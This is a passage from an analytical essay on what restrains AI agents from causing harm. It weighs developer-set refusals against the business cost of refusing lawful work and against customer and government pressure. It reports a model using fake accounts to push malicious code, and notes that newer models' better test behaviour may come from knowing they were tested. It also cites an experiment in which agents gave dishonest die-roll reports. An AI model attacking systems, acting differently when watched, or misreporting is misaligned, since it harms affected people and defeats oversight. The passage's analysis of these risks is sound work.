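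An attack like this would be a crime if a person carried it out, so it provides little direct evidence about lawful harm. But a model that can correctly identify an obvious wrong and still commit it is unlikely to be more careful about a subtle one. Newer models behaved better when the tests were repeated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. If the models knew, the improvement may not carry over outside tests.

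### Restraint that depends on the developer

In the background section's inequality, a trained refusal takes the place of M, the managers' reluctance to cause harm. But the developer decides how reluctant its agents are, whereas a manager's reluctance comes from the manager's own conscience. When the harm is lawful, the developer faces no legal penalty, so its decision depends on its own conscience and on how much a public reaction would hurt it.

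Suppose an agent's refusals of lawful work cost its developer $30 million a year in lost business. Without the refusals, the developer estimates a 10 per cent chance each year of a scandal costing $500 million, an expected loss of $50 million, so it keeps them. If the public loses interest and the chance falls to 4 per cent, the expected loss falls to $20 million. The developer will then keep the refusals only if its managers are willing to give up $10 million a year for them.

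Developers take reputational losses into account. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from October 2025, listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and Anthropic tells Claude in its constitution to weigh harm to the company's reputation. Some of the restraint in today's models therefore comes from public pressure.

Customers may push the other way. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent by its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Governments can push too, as the US government did when it stopped using Anthropic's models over the limits the company had set. A developer that gave in could weaken a refusal in its next version as quickly as Claude's coding behaviour improved. Its published rules might not reveal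 the change, because models don't always match them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect its new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report.
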